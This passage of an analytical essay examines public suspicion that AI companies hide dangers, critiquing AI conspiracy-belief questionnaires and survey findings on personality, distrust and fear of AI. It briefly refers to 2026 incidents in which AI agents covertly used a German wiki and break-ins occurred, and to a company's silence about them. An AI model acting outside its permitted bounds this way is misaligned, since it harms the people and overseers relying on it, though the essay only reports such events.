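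Whether Keeley's argument applies depends partly on how many people know the secret. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of talking to a journalist in any month, independently of the others, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99 raised to the power (people × months). Ten people have an 82 per cent chance of keeping a secret for two months, while a hundred people have about 6 chances in a million of keeping one for a year. On these invented figures, a few officials could quite believably have kept quiet about a wiki for some weeks, but a large, long-running plot is very hard to believe.

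But the result depends heavily on how free people are to talk. If threats or contracts cut each person's monthly chance of talking to 0.1 per cent, the hundred people would have a 30 per cent chance of keeping the secret for a year. OpenAI's exit agreements therefore matter even if they covered up nothing in particular, because people's silence is good evidence that nothing is hidden only if they can speak without losing their savings.

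Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in conspiracy theories, accepts in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form* that organisations do conceal damaging information, and he considers it reasonable to suspect AI companies of withholding some. He thinks it goes too far to believe, for example, that companies are deliberately building AI to eliminate jobs so that citizens come to depend on a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. The suspicion he accepts is a concealment belief, and the jobs plot is an AI conspiracy belief. Dow thinks the problem begins when people treat a plot as the only possible explanation and take contrary evidence as further proof of it.

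The particularists have the better approach to the disclosure record, because the wiki story and the secret sentient AI have little in common except an accusation of secrecy. Conspiracy mentality is a habit of mind, not a theory. A person with a strong conspiracy mentality accepts accusations of secrecy as readily as a strict generalist doubts them. In August 2026, such a person might have correctly assumed that OpenAI was hiding another incident, without relying on any evidence.

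A researcher could try to separate habitual distrust from distrust based on evidence by asking how people respond to a voluntary disclosure. Anthropic's report of break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed should make a fair-minded reader think somewhat better of its candour, but some people would conclude that it must be hiding something worse. That response can come from a refusal to accept any evidence of honesty, but it isn't always foolish. People who suspected the same of OpenAI after its announcement of 21 July had their suspicion supported about six weeks later, when the wiki story came out.

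### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

Other critics instead suspect AI companies of exaggerating how dangerous their systems are. One supposed motive is sales, because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. Tom's Hardware described Anthropic's marketing for its Mythos model as "deliberately fearmongering for attention".

The other supposed motive is to secure regulation that favors large companies. Safety rules usually cost a small company more, relative to its income, than a large one, so established developers could use public fear to keep out competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this strategy in October 2025. OpenAI proposes in a policy statement that leading developers work together on "industry-led standards", which a suspicious reader could see as support for this view. But the statement also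 calls for international agreement on when development should slow or stop, which would restrain OpenAI as well as its rivals.

President Trump has gone further, calling warnings about rogue AI a "hoax" and efforts to restrict AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. This is a conspiracy theory about the people who give the warnings, and as Dow points out, Trump offered no evidence of a plot.

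The events of 2026 make it hard to argue that companies invented the danger. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI did, and outsiders exposed the agents' use of the wiki. The incidents have also hurt the companies. OpenAI reports that tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and both it and Anthropic now have to answer subpoenas. Still, a company can use a true warning to sell a product. Tom's Hardware complained about the marketing but welcomed Mozilla's fixes for hundreds of software weaknesses. A real break-in is also weak evidence for a forecast of human extinction, so a person can accept everything in the table above and still think talk of extinction is hype.

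Suspicion of AI companies can make people either more or less afraid of AI. A suspicious person may think the companies are hiding dangers, or may dismiss warnings about AI because the companies profit from them. Some people combine the two and argue that talk of distant catastrophe distracts from harms the companies are causing now. If suspicion made half of highly suspicious people more worried and the other half less worried by the same amount, the effects would cancel out in the average. A survey would then find no correlation between conspiracy mentality and fear of AI, even though suspicion had changed how worried each of these people was.

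## Questionnaires that measure belief in hidden AI dangers

Psychologists published at least two questionnaires about AI conspiracy theories in 2025. Neither has a separate score for the belief that AI developers hide dangers, and a person could agree with many of the statements out of worry or general knowledge, without suspecting a plot.

### The AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale

The longer questionnaire is the AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale (AICBS), which Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues developed in Turkish (*Dark Future*, 2025). They looked at conspiracy theories on social networks and earlier research on worries about AI, then wrote 49 statements on five themes: global control, disinformation, human labour and intelligence, the arms race, and personal relationships. Seven experts in the Turkish language or in measurement reviewed the draft, and the researchers followed their advice to reword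 some statements and drop five.

In May and June 2024, 788 adults who followed a link on Facebook, WhatsApp or an internet forum rated the remaining 44 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their mean age was 25. These AICBS volunteers were much better educated than the Turkish public. Among them, 37 per cent were graduates, compared with 13 per cent of the 1,587 Turkish adults in a national face-to-face survey reported in *Komplo Raporu* (Engin, Erensü and colleagues, 2026).

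Lin and colleagues randomly split the volunteers into two samples. They used the answers of the first 423 people for an exploratory factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. A statement's "loading" on a group measures how closely the answers to it follow that group. The researchers dropped statements that loaded below 0.4 on every group or above 0.4 on more than one, which left 30 statements in five groups that matched the planned themes. They then tested this grouping on the other 365 people. The model fitted acceptably, though one index of fit, the CFI, was 0.913, just above the minimum of 0.90. Both samples came from the same recruitment drive, so the test can't show whether people outside it would answer in the same pattern.

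The five themes overlap a good deal. Together they explain 63 per cent of the variance in the answers, but the first factor alone explains 42 per cent and the next only 8. For each pair of themes, Lin and colleagues also calculated a ratio that approaches 1 when respondents don't distinguish between the two. They used an upper limit of 0.85, and the ratio for labour and personal relationships was 0.84.

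A short form, the AICBS-5, uses the statement with the highest loading from each theme. Cronbach's alpha, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistently people answer a set of statements, is 0.799 for these five statements and 0.954 for the full 30. The full scale has a higher alpha because it is longer, and alpha rises with the number of statements, k. The average correlation between statements is roughly α / (k − (k − 1)α), which gives similar values of 0.44 for the short form and 0.41 for the full scale.

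Nobody has shown that the AICBS works outside Turkey. Lin and colleagues asked for validations in other languages, but none seems to have appeared by December 2026. Scopus lists only five citations of their article. Lin and colleagues also didn't test whether people give the same answers a few weeks later. Some of the same researchers have since worked on a different questionnaire, which Üztemur, Gökalp and colleagues (2026) presented in *Measuring conspiracy beliefs in social media contexts*.

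### What the scores correlate with

The volunteers also answered questionnaires about general conspiracy belief, anxiety about AI, and anomie, a sense that society is failing ordinary people. The questionnaire on general conspiracy belief was the five-item scale that Dagnall and colleagues tested in Britain.

AICBS scores correlated more strongly with fear that AI will replace jobs (0.65) than with general conspiracy belief (0.51) or anomie (0.38). The shared variance, which is the square of the correlation, was 42 per cent for job fear, 26 per cent for general conspiracy belief and 14 per cent for anomie.

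Random error in people's answers lowers all these correlations, and it lowers them most for the least reliable questionnaires. To estimate what the correlation would be without the error, a researcher divides it by the square root of the product of the two alphas. The alpha for job fear was 0.881, so the calculation is

0.65 / √(0.954 × 0.881) = 0.65 / 0.917 ≈ 0.71

and the shared variance rises from 42 to 50 per cent. The short form correlated with job fear at only 0.60, but the same correction raises that to 0.72, so the shorter scale seems to measure much the same thing with more error. For anomie, which the researchers measured with three statements and an alpha of 0.651, the correction gives 0.48.

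Unreliable measurement is unlikely to explain why general conspiracy belief comes second to job fear. If the general conspiracy belief questionnaire had an alpha of 0.80, correcting for unreliability would raise 0.51 to 0.58, and an alpha of 0.70 would raise it to 0.62. To reach 0.71, the alpha would have to be about 0.54, which is very low for a questionnaire that Lin and colleagues describe as having good properties.

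The correction removes only random error. Some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown, which makes their answers look consistent and raises their scores on every questionnaire of this kind. This tendency could have inflated all three correlations, before and after correction.

### Conspiracy belief or worry about AI

Someone can agree with many AICBS statements without suspecting anyone of hiding anything. For example, a translator might expect AI to take his job because AI companies have openly predicted that it will do work like his. He might also have read newspaper articles about autonomous weapons and about teenagers who prefer chatbots to friends. He would probably agree with many of the statements on labour, arms and relationships. One statement that Lin and colleagues wrote, "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans",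 is a forecast that involves no plotters or secrets.

The correlations for each theme suggest that many volunteers were like Emre. The average scores in this table combine the separate averages for men and women.

| Theme | Statements | Average score (1 to 5) | Correlation with job fear | Correlation with general conspiracy belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour and intelligence | 7 | 3.9 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
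| Personal relationships | 5 | 4.0 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Arms race and world peace | 5 | 4.0 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Global control | 8 | 3.4 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Disinformation | 5 | 3.7 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Every theme is more closely related to job fear than to general conspiracy belief, although only one theme is about jobs. The averages are also high, and a typical volunteer agreed with most of the statements. If agreement is a sign of conspiracy belief, then such belief was normal among young, educated Turks.

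The strong correlation between the AICBS and AI anxiety comes partly from how the researchers wrote the scale. One of the earlier studies they consulted for ideas, by Wang and Wang, is the source of the AI anxiety questionnaire. They later tested the AICBS against that same questionnaire and treated the correlation as evidence that their scale is valid.

The differences between groups of volunteers support the same conclusion. Women scored slightly higher than men (3.73 against 3.56). In Quinnipiac's American poll, women were also more afraid of AI than men were, but both had similar views of AI companies. Graduates averaged 3.75 and people with only a high-school education 3.51, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Psychologists usually find, however, that educated people believe fewer conspiracy theories. The graduates may just have read more about AI's effects on work and war.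 But only 92 volunteers had stopped at high school, and the gap on the short form was not statistically significant, so this result may not replicate.

The AICBS's correlation of 0.51 with general conspiracy belief is a little higher than the average of 0.44 that Uscinski and colleagues found for 39 specific conspiracy theories, so the scale does seem to measure conspiracy belief. The figure of 0.71 for job fear is below the limit of 0.85 that Lin and colleagues used to decide whether two themes were distinct, so the scale isn't just a measure of job fear. However, the ratios between the scale's own themes run from 0.63 to 0.84, so job fear could almost be counted as a sixth theme.

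The correlation between general conspiracy belief and job fear would help to settle the matter, but Lin and colleagues don't report it. If it were 0.30, the correlation between AICBS scores and general conspiracy belief among people with equal job fear would be

(0.51 − 0.65 × 0.30) / √((1 − 0.65²) × (1 − 0.30²)) ≈ 0.43

and if it were 0.50, the answer would be 0.28. In both cases some link with conspiracy belief remains after allowing for fear. The AICBS probably measures a gloomy view of AI's future that conspiracy-minded people are more likely to hold, but that many others hold too.

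The survey questions used by Engin and colleagues, sociologists at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, have the same problem more obviously. In a chapter on AI conspiracy theories, they report that 62 per cent of Turkish adults agreed that AI will control people's lives in the future, and 55 per cent that it will surpass the human mind. Neither statement involves a plot, but most of the statements in their chapter on the environment do. For example, 54 per cent agreed that Western states prevent Turkey from using its underground resources. Comparing the two chapters therefore can't establish whether Turks are more conspiratorial about AI than about the environment, because these AI statements are predictions and the environmental ones are mostly accusations.

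Researchers can measure fear of AI without asking about conspiracies. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, asked 891 Germans how threatening they found AI in medicine, recruitment and lending. Respondents saw little threat in an AI that recognised an illness or recommended a therapy, but more in one that decided on the treatment by itself. Researchers could give this questionnaire and the AICBS to the same people to measure how much AICBS scores vary independently of perceived threat.

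### Plots by people and plots by machines

The other AI questionnaire has ten statements on familiar conspiracy themes such as mind control, surveillance and rigged elections. Five describe plots by people, such as "AI technology is being used by governments and corporations to constantly monitor individuals", and five describe plots by AI itself, such as "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity". In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) gave it to 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. The average rating was 3.17 on a scale from 1 to 7, so these respondents tended to disagree.

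Scores on the statements about human plotters and those about AI plotters correlated at 0.78, and Zhao and colleagues merged them into a single score. The statistical case for merging them is fairly strong. The alpha for all ten statements was 0.92, which implies an alpha of about 0.87 for each set of five if the two sets are equally variable and equally reliable. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to about 0.90, so the people who suspect governments and companies are mostly the same people who suspect AI.

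However, the merged model fits poorly on one of the three indices that the researchers report. The RMSEA measures how far a model's predicted correlations are from the real ones, after allowing for how simple the model is. It is calculated from the misfit (χ²), the degrees of freedom (df) and the sample size (N):

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))) = √((225.129 − 35) / (35 × 299)) ≈ 0.135

Lin and colleagues allowed at most 0.08. A value of 0.135 means that some statements are related in ways that a single factor can't explain. People may distinguish between human and AI plotters, or two statements about surveillance may just have similar wording. Researchers could investigate this by testing whether a model with two correlated factors fits much better.

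Even a perfect correlation would not make the two beliefs the same, because a correlation does not reflect differences in average ratings. If every respondent rated the statements about people three points higher than those about AI, the correlation would be 1, but the merged score would not show that most respondents accepted one accusation and rejected the other.

The merged score complicates research on distrust of developers because only the statements about people could refer to developers. Someone who thinks AI is plotting against humanity might see its makers as naive victims. Zhao and colleagues also used their questionnaire in experiments that varied how independent an AI seemed, but the merged score can't show whether such a change makes people more suspicious of companies or more afraid of machines.

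### Cover-ups of other technologies

The existing question closest to measuring belief in hidden AI dangers comes from research on technology in general. In *Deeper Down the Rabbit Hole*, Trang, Kraemer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 122 articles published by March 2023 on specific conspiracy theories. Beliefs about the hidden dangers or evil purposes of vaccines came up 18 times, and those about the concealed dangers of genetically modified crops came up five times. Technology came up 16 times, half of them about 5G mobile networks. None of the listed technology theories was about AI.

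In an initial survey in December 2022, Trang and colleagues had asked 1,007 Americans about ten theories about technology from a conspiracy forum. Thirty-six per cent agreed that Amazon secretly records people through its Echo speakers to manipulate them, but only 3 per cent thought that powerful groups use iPhones to control minds. The most relevant theory here was that drug companies manipulate Wikipedia articles to hide the severe consequences of medical treatments. Only 15 per cent had heard it before, but 22 per cent agreed with it. At least some people must have accepted it on first hearing, presumably because it fitted what they already thought of drug companies. People could easily respond the same way to a survey question about AI companies.

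For their main studies, the researchers adapted four statements from a questionnaire on vaccines. In the version about Germany's app for tracing COVID-19 contacts, one statement was "The government covers up the dangers posed by the Corona-Warn-App". Replacing the government and the app with an AI company and its models would make this a direct question about concealment belief. The other three statements concern a hidden purpose for the app or deception about the need for it, so a single score for all four combines concealment belief with broader suspicions. In a later version about DiCa, a fictional device for cars, the culprits were the manufacturer "and hidden actors", so agreeing meant believing in a plot rather than only in a company's silence.

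One of the experiments shows why a high score is hard to interpret. Half of 659 Americans read an article in which a respected expert reported that DiCa had hidden functions and secretly sent out data. They averaged 4.35 out of 7 on the four statements, compared with 3.15 for people who read a neutral article. Trang and colleagues describe this as a rise in technology conspiracy beliefs. But an apparently reliable source had just told these readers that the device had hidden functions, so it was reasonable for them to agree with the statements.

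### Which statements a well-informed person could accept

Few of the published statements about AI are plainly false. The table shortens some of them.

| Statement | Source | Are people hiding something? | Could a well-informed person agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will surpass human intelligence and become capable of ruling humans | Lin and colleagues | No | Yes, as a forecast, though experts disagree about it |
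| Only a handful of people will be the power behind an AI-controlled world order | Lin and colleagues | Not explicitly | In part: a few companies lead the field, but the world order is speculation |
| AI will control people's lives | Engin and colleagues | No | It depends on what "control" means |
| Governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly | Zhao and colleagues | No | Largely: AI surveillance is public knowledge, though "constantly" is an exaggeration |
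| AI intentionally collects information to control humanity | Zhao and colleagues | No, the plotter is AI | No, there is no good evidence for it |
| A technology's maker covers up its dangers | Trang and colleagues | Yes | It depends on the maker and the date |

Only the last statement is about hiding a danger. Its truth also varies most from case to case, as OpenAI's silence about its agents' use of a German wiki shows.

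Lin and colleagues suggest that governments could use the AICBS to identify people's conspiratorial tendencies and design programmes to stop conspiracy theories from spreading. Because the scale can mislabel true or reasonable beliefs, a programme that selected people by their scores would probably enrol many people like Emre, whose beliefs don't need correcting.

### What a clean measure would contain

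A good question about concealment belief would specify who knows of a serious danger and has chosen not to tell the public. It would leave out motives, forecasts and anything the AI might be planning. For example, respondents could rate how likely it is that "at least one leading AI company knows of a serious danger in its systems and is deliberately keeping it from the public". Emre would give this a low rating, and so would Dana, the invented pharmacist, despite her distrust of AI companies. The answers should include "don't know", since many of Quinnipiac's respondents chose a similar answer when it was offered.

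Even a clearly worded statement would not show why people agree with it. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2019), in *The Conspiracy Mentality Scale*, found that answers to general statements about conspiracies separate into two factors, irrational suspicion and rational scepticism, which predict belief in different kinds of conspiracy. This suggests that a questionnaire about AI companies could also measure the two separately.

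A questionnaire could mix documented cases of concealment with invented ones. Suppose two people each read ten cases of each kind. One accepts eight documented cases and two invented ones, while the other accepts eight of each. They would score the same on a questionnaire with only documented cases. With both kinds, the difference between the two counts (six for the first person, zero for the second) measures how well each person tells true accusations from false ones. The total (10 for the first, 16 for the second) measures how readily each believes an accusation.

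Invented claims seem to work for measuring belief in hidden AI dangers. *Fictitious Conspiracy, Paranormal, and Pseudoscience Beliefs Are Closely Related to Their Regular Counterparts*, a study with Turkish and British samples, found that people who hold ordinary conspiracy, paranormal or pseudoscientific beliefs are also more likely to accept made-up claims they can't have heard before. For AI, the claims should be about a fictional company, because a made-up accusation against a real one might turn out to be true.

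General conspiracy questionnaires also include statements about cover-ups, which could inflate their correlation with the new measure. For example, the five-item scale that Lin and colleagues used includes the statement "Evidence of alien contact is being concealed from the public". Researchers could check how much this overlap matters by recalculating the correlation without such statements.

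## Surveys of conspiracy thinking and personality

Nobody seems to have published a survey that measures personality alongside a direct question about whether AI developers hide dangers. Psychologists have instead studied how personality relates to liking AI, fearing it and suspecting plots that involve it. Their results suggest that suspicious people tend to like AI less, but the link is weak, and several personality findings contradict one another.

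### Conspiracy mentality and liking for AI

In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of conspiracy mentality and attitudes to AI, by Stein and colleagues. That study measured attitudes with the ATTARI-12, a questionnaire of twelve statements about what people think of AI, how they feel about it and what they intend to do with it. One statement is "I want to use technologies that rely on AI", as quoted in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, an experiment that used the same questionnaire. Half the statements are favourable and half unfavourable, so a person who agrees with everything scores in the middle. Scores are fairly stable. When 150 German students answered the questionnaire twice, about a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.80.

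For their personality study, Stein and colleagues recruited 353 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They removed 55 for careless or hasty answers. About two thirds of the remaining 298 were men, and more than two thirds had a university degree. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They departed from the plan once, by keeping people who finished the survey in three to four minutes, and the results were much the same without those people.

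They then ran a regression in four steps, adding a group of predictors at each step and checking how much more of the variance in attitudes the model explained. Age and sex explained 2 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The Big Five added 8 percentage points, the Dark Triad less than 1, and conspiracy mentality 4, for a total of 14 per cent. Any model with eleven predictors explains some variance by chance, and the standard correction for this lowers the total to about 11 per cent.

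Only three predictors were significant in the final model. More agreeable people liked AI more (a coefficient of 0.27), while people with a stronger conspiracy mentality (-0.22) and older people (-0.17) liked it less. The simple correlation between conspiracy mentality and attitude was also -0.22, so age, sex and the other personality traits don't account for the link.

A coefficient of -0.22 is small in practical terms. The average attitude in this sample was 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.81. Conspiracy mentality averaged 3.36, with a standard deviation of 0.94. The predicted attitude of someone with the highest possible conspiracy mentality, 5, is therefore

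3.60 − 0.22 × 0.81 × (5 − 3.36) / 0.94 ≈ 3.29

which is still on the favourable side of the neutral point, 3. The most suspicious people in this sample were less keen on AI than the others, but they were not typically hostile to it. People who earn money through a website may be unusually comfortable with technology, so the same calculation could come out differently for the general public.

The ATTARI-12 measures attitudes to AI, not trust in the companies that build it. Its instructions deliberately describe AI as a general set of capabilities rather than as particular products. Dana, the invented pharmacist who distrusts AI companies, might still be glad to use their software to check prescriptions, and would then score as someone who likes AI. Quinnipiac's American poll found a similar split among college graduates.

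Stein and colleagues think trust in developers explains their result. Most people can't judge AI for themselves, so they consider the intentions of the people behind it, and someone who suspects powerful groups in general will suspect these people too. This is plausible, and the sizes of the correlations are compatible with it. Suppose that distrust of developers accounts for the whole effect and correlates at -0.50 with liking AI. Conspiracy mentality would then have to correlate with that distrust at 0.44, since 0.44 × -0.50 = -0.22. Uscinski and colleagues found the same average correlation, 0.44, between conspiracy thinking and specific conspiracy theories. But Stein's team didn't ask about developers, so the -0.50 is a guess and the explanation remains untested.

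### Distrust of corporations

*The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (Schepman and Rodway, 2022) comes closer to the subject because it also measured distrust of corporations in general. The survey, conducted in July 2021, covered 300 adults in the United Kingdom. Thirteen questions measured this distrust, with statements such as "Corporations are driven by greed", and six measured trust in other people. The outcomes were two scores for attitudes to AI, one for appreciation of its benefits and one for tolerance of its drawbacks.

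People who distrusted corporations had a more negative view of both AI's benefits and its drawbacks. In a model that also included demographics, personality and general trust, the coefficient for corporate distrust was -0.16 for benefits and -0.32 for drawbacks. The drawbacks figure is partly circular, because two of the eight statements about drawbacks are "Organisations use Artificial Intelligence unethically" and "Artificial Intelligence is used to spy on people". A person who thinks badly of corporations has a reason to agree with both, whatever they think of AI. None of the statements about benefits has this problem, so -0.16 is probably the better estimate of how far distrust of companies affects people's view of AI itself.

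The answers to individual statements suggest that people judge AI and its users separately. Respondents averaged 3.28 on the statement about spying and 3.14 on the one about unethical organisations, which leans towards agreement if the scores run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They averaged only 2.67 on "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Answers about unethical organisations were also only weakly related to the rest of the drawbacks score. The factor loadings were 0.42 for that statement and 0.80 for finding AI sinister, which gives an expected correlation of about 0.33 between the two answers (0.42 × 0.80). Many of these people must have suspected the organisations without finding the technology sinister.

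Trust in people in general, by contrast, predicted a better view of AI's benefits (0.16) but had no significant relationship with tolerance of its drawbacks (0.07). Schepman and Rodway suggest that this may reflect whom the public credits for AI's benefits and whom it blames for the harm. If so, a general questionnaire about trust would miss much of what people hold against AI companies, and researchers would do better to ask about companies directly.

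### The Big Five and the Dark Triad

This table compares the final regression coefficients from the two studies. A positive number always means a more favourable view of AI, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Predictor | Attitude to AI (Stein and colleagues) | Appreciation of benefits (Schepman and Rodway) | Tolerance of drawbacks (Schepman and Rodway) |
|---|---|---|---|
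| Agreeableness | 0.27* | -0.01 | 0.13* |
| Extraversion | 0.07 | -0.22* | -0.21* |
| Conscientiousness | -0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18* |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 | -0.10 | 0.04 |
| Openness | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Age | -0.17* | -0.33* | -0.14* |
| Conspiracy mentality | -0.22* | not measured | not measured |
| Corporate distrust | not measured | -0.16* | -0.32* |
| Trust in other people | not measured | 0.16* | 0.07 |

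Of the five personality traits, agreeableness has the most consistent support as a predictor of attitudes toward AI. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality traits*, a study of 253 students in China, also found that agreeableness correlated with positive attitudes, at 0.19. It correlated at 0.33 with a score labelled "negative attitudes". Either agreeable students saw more of both the good and the bad in AI, or a high score means tolerance of the negatives, as it does for Schepman and Rodway.

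Part of the effect of agreeableness may be an effect of trust. In the questionnaire Schepman and Rodway used, trust is one of three components of agreeableness, along with compassion and respectfulness. Their regression also included a separate measure of trust, which would have accounted for some of the association. This could be why agreeableness looks like a weaker predictor in their study than in Stein's, where conspiracy mentality was the only other predictor so closely related to trust.

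The findings on extraversion conflict. In Britain, introverts liked AI more, which Schepman and Rodway put down to a preference for dealing with algorithms. In the American sample, extraversion made no difference. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, a study of attitudes to ChatGPT, found that among women, extraverts were less likely to see the chatbot as a danger to humanity, the opposite of the British result. Any of these results is easy to explain after the fact. Until someone predicts when the direction will change, extraversion is not a useful guide to who fears AI, let alone who distrusts its developers.

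The Dark Triad traits have almost no relation to liking AI. Stein and colleagues expected Machiavellian people to dislike AI and narcissists and psychopaths to like it, but found none of these effects. Machiavellianism had a weak simple correlation with attitude toward AI (-0.11), but the lower agreeableness of Machiavellian people can account for all of it. Agreeableness correlated at 0.22 with attitude and at -0.50 with Machiavellianism, and the product of those two correlations is -0.11.

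Belief in conspiracy theories is much more clearly linked to the Dark Triad traits than dislike of AI is. In the American survey by Uscinski and colleagues, Machiavellianism and psychopathy each correlated significantly with 92 per cent of the 39 theories, and narcissism with 87 per cent. All three traits also correlated with conspiracy mentality in Stein's sample, with coefficients between 0.26 and 0.33. So the people who dislike AI are not, on the whole, the people drawn to conspiracy theories. Researchers could also test whether the Dark Triad traits correlate with the belief that AI developers hide dangers. If they don't, that would be some evidence that people come to this belief differently from most conspiracy theories.

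Older people had a worse view of AI in both studies, but in February 2026 Pew found that Americans under 30 were more likely than those over 50 to expect AI to harm society. This difference may come from the questions and samples, or the age pattern may have reversed, because young people's experience of AI has changed a great deal since Schepman and Rodway's survey in 2021. The personality coefficients come from the same period and may be equally out of date.

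General views of science seem to matter more than any of these traits. *Conditional Values* (2026), a comparison of many countries, found that belief in the benefits of science and technology was the leading predictor of how people evaluate AI. The researchers measured accuracy by how often a statistical model gave a higher score to someone who favours AI than to someone who doesn't. Removing this belief from the model made it get about two more of every hundred pairs wrong. That loss is small for the leading predictor, partly because the other predictors contain some of the same information. Nobody has checked whether conspiracy mentality would still predict dislike of AI among people with equally high opinions of science.

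### Who expects AI to end in catastrophe

A general attitude scale may be too mild to detect what leads people to expect disaster. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano studied this more directly in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. "P(doom)" is AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023, half of whom first chatted with an AI system for at least ten minutes.

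Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports that most respondents disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were more agreeable, had higher self-esteem or had better social skills were more optimistic about AI's large-scale effects, while lonely people and those high in neuroticism were less optimistic. The agreeableness result fits the other studies, but the neuroticism result doesn't. Stein's team found no effect of neuroticism, perhaps because anxious people can fear a catastrophe without disliking AI in general. But neuroticism also made no difference to Schepman and Rodway's drawbacks score, which included questions about whether AI is dangerous and whether thinking about its future makes people shiver. The personality questionnaire in the p(doom) study had only two items for each of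 five traits, so its results deserve less weight.

The title of Hedrih's article is out of date, since 73 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents in September 2026 were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's wording was milder than that of the 2023 study, but the public had also heard much more about the subject by then. People who hold a minority fear may well have unusual personalities, but personality explains less once most people share the fear. The correlations with loneliness and neuroticism could therefore have weakened since 2023, even if lonely and anxious people are just as worried as before.

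Some people expect the world to end whatever happens with AI. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Matthew Billet, Cindel White and colleagues developed a questionnaire about such beliefs in six pilot studies with 2,079 people. Its questions cover how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will, how much control the respondent has over it, and whether it will be a good thing. They then surveyed 1,409 American adults from six groups: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

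Nearly a third of the Americans surveyed in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) expected the world to end in their lifetime. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read about one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risk, which covered unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, judged their assigned risk to be more severe. Those who expected God to bring about the end were less willing to support extreme measures against the risk, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. People who looked forward to the end tolerated more risk but also supported extreme measures more, which puzzled the researchers.

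These patterns remained after Billet and colleagues controlled for conspiratorial thinking, neuroticism and conservatism. Apocalyptic belief therefore seems to be a source of risk perception separate from suspicion. Someone who believes the last days have begun might see AI as one of the signs and be terrified of it, while still thinking the engineers who build it are honest. That person would be among the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll but not among those who distrust AI's leaders.

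The study provides less evidence about AI than its size suggests. Participants were divided among five kinds of risk, so only about 280 read about technology, and the published accounts describe effects across all five. In comments to DW, Billet did name AI, along with climate change and pandemics, among the risks that these people see as more severe. The result is also partly circular, because a person who says that humans will soon destroy the world has already said that at least one man-made risk is very serious.

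### Plots and the independence of AI

Zhao and colleagues measured conspiracy beliefs about AI, but related them to how people see AI rather than to their personalities. In their first study, 300 participants rated AI on intelligence, transparency, autonomy (how far AI can operate without human help) and what the researchers call interdependence (how well the interests of AI match those of its users).

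| What participants thought or felt about AI | Correlation with AI conspiracy belief |
|---|---|
| It threatens society | 0.63 |
| It threatens me | 0.59 |
| It takes away my control over my life | 0.54 |
| It makes me feel powerless | 0.53 |
| It is autonomous | 0.32 |
| It is intelligent | 0.09 |
| It is transparent | 0.00 |
| Its interests match ours | -0.19 |

Autonomy and matching interests were still significant when the researchers put all four qualities in one regression with age, sex and education. The paper gives the coefficient for autonomy as -0.317, which would mean that people who see AI as more independent believe in fewer conspiracies. The minus sign is a misprint. The confidence interval beside it runs from 0.202 to 0.433, with a midpoint of +0.317, and the simple correlation is also positive.

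Some of the link with autonomy comes from the questionnaire itself, because a person who thinks AI can do nothing without human instructions has to reject the five statements that accuse AI of plotting. Zhao and colleagues combined these with the five statements about human plotters into one score, so we can't tell from that score whether autonomy also predicted agreement with the statements about humans.

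The correlation for transparency was exactly zero in a sample of 300, so a true correlation stronger than about 0.11 in either direction is unlikely. But the transparency questions were about whether lay people can understand AI's decisions, not about whether companies are open. A person can find a chatbot baffling but think its developer is open, or the reverse. The study therefore can't show whether AI companies would face fewer conspiracy theories if they published more.

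The researchers also tested whether perceived threat mediated the effects of autonomy and interdependence. Their hypothesis was that an AI seems threatening when it is independent or doesn't serve its users, and that people explain the threat by imagining a plot. Perceived threat to society accounted for roughly a third of the effect of autonomy (0.107 of 0.317) and two fifths of the effect of interdependence. Feeling personally threatened or powerless didn't account for a significant part of either effect. Participants felt little personal threat, averaging 1.89 out of 7, compared with 2.82 for the threat to society.

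The causation could just as easily run the other way. Someone who already believes that governments use AI to control the population will naturally say that AI threatens society. The survey can't distinguish between these two explanations, which is why Zhao's team went on to run experiments. The team also didn't measure conspiracy mentality, so we can't tell how many of these participants were suspicious of AI in particular and how many would have agreed with similar statements about vaccines or banks.

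### Whether there is a general suspicious mindset

Stein's explanation assumes that people have a general readiness to see plots, which shapes their view of AI. Psychologists disagree about whether this readiness causes specific beliefs.

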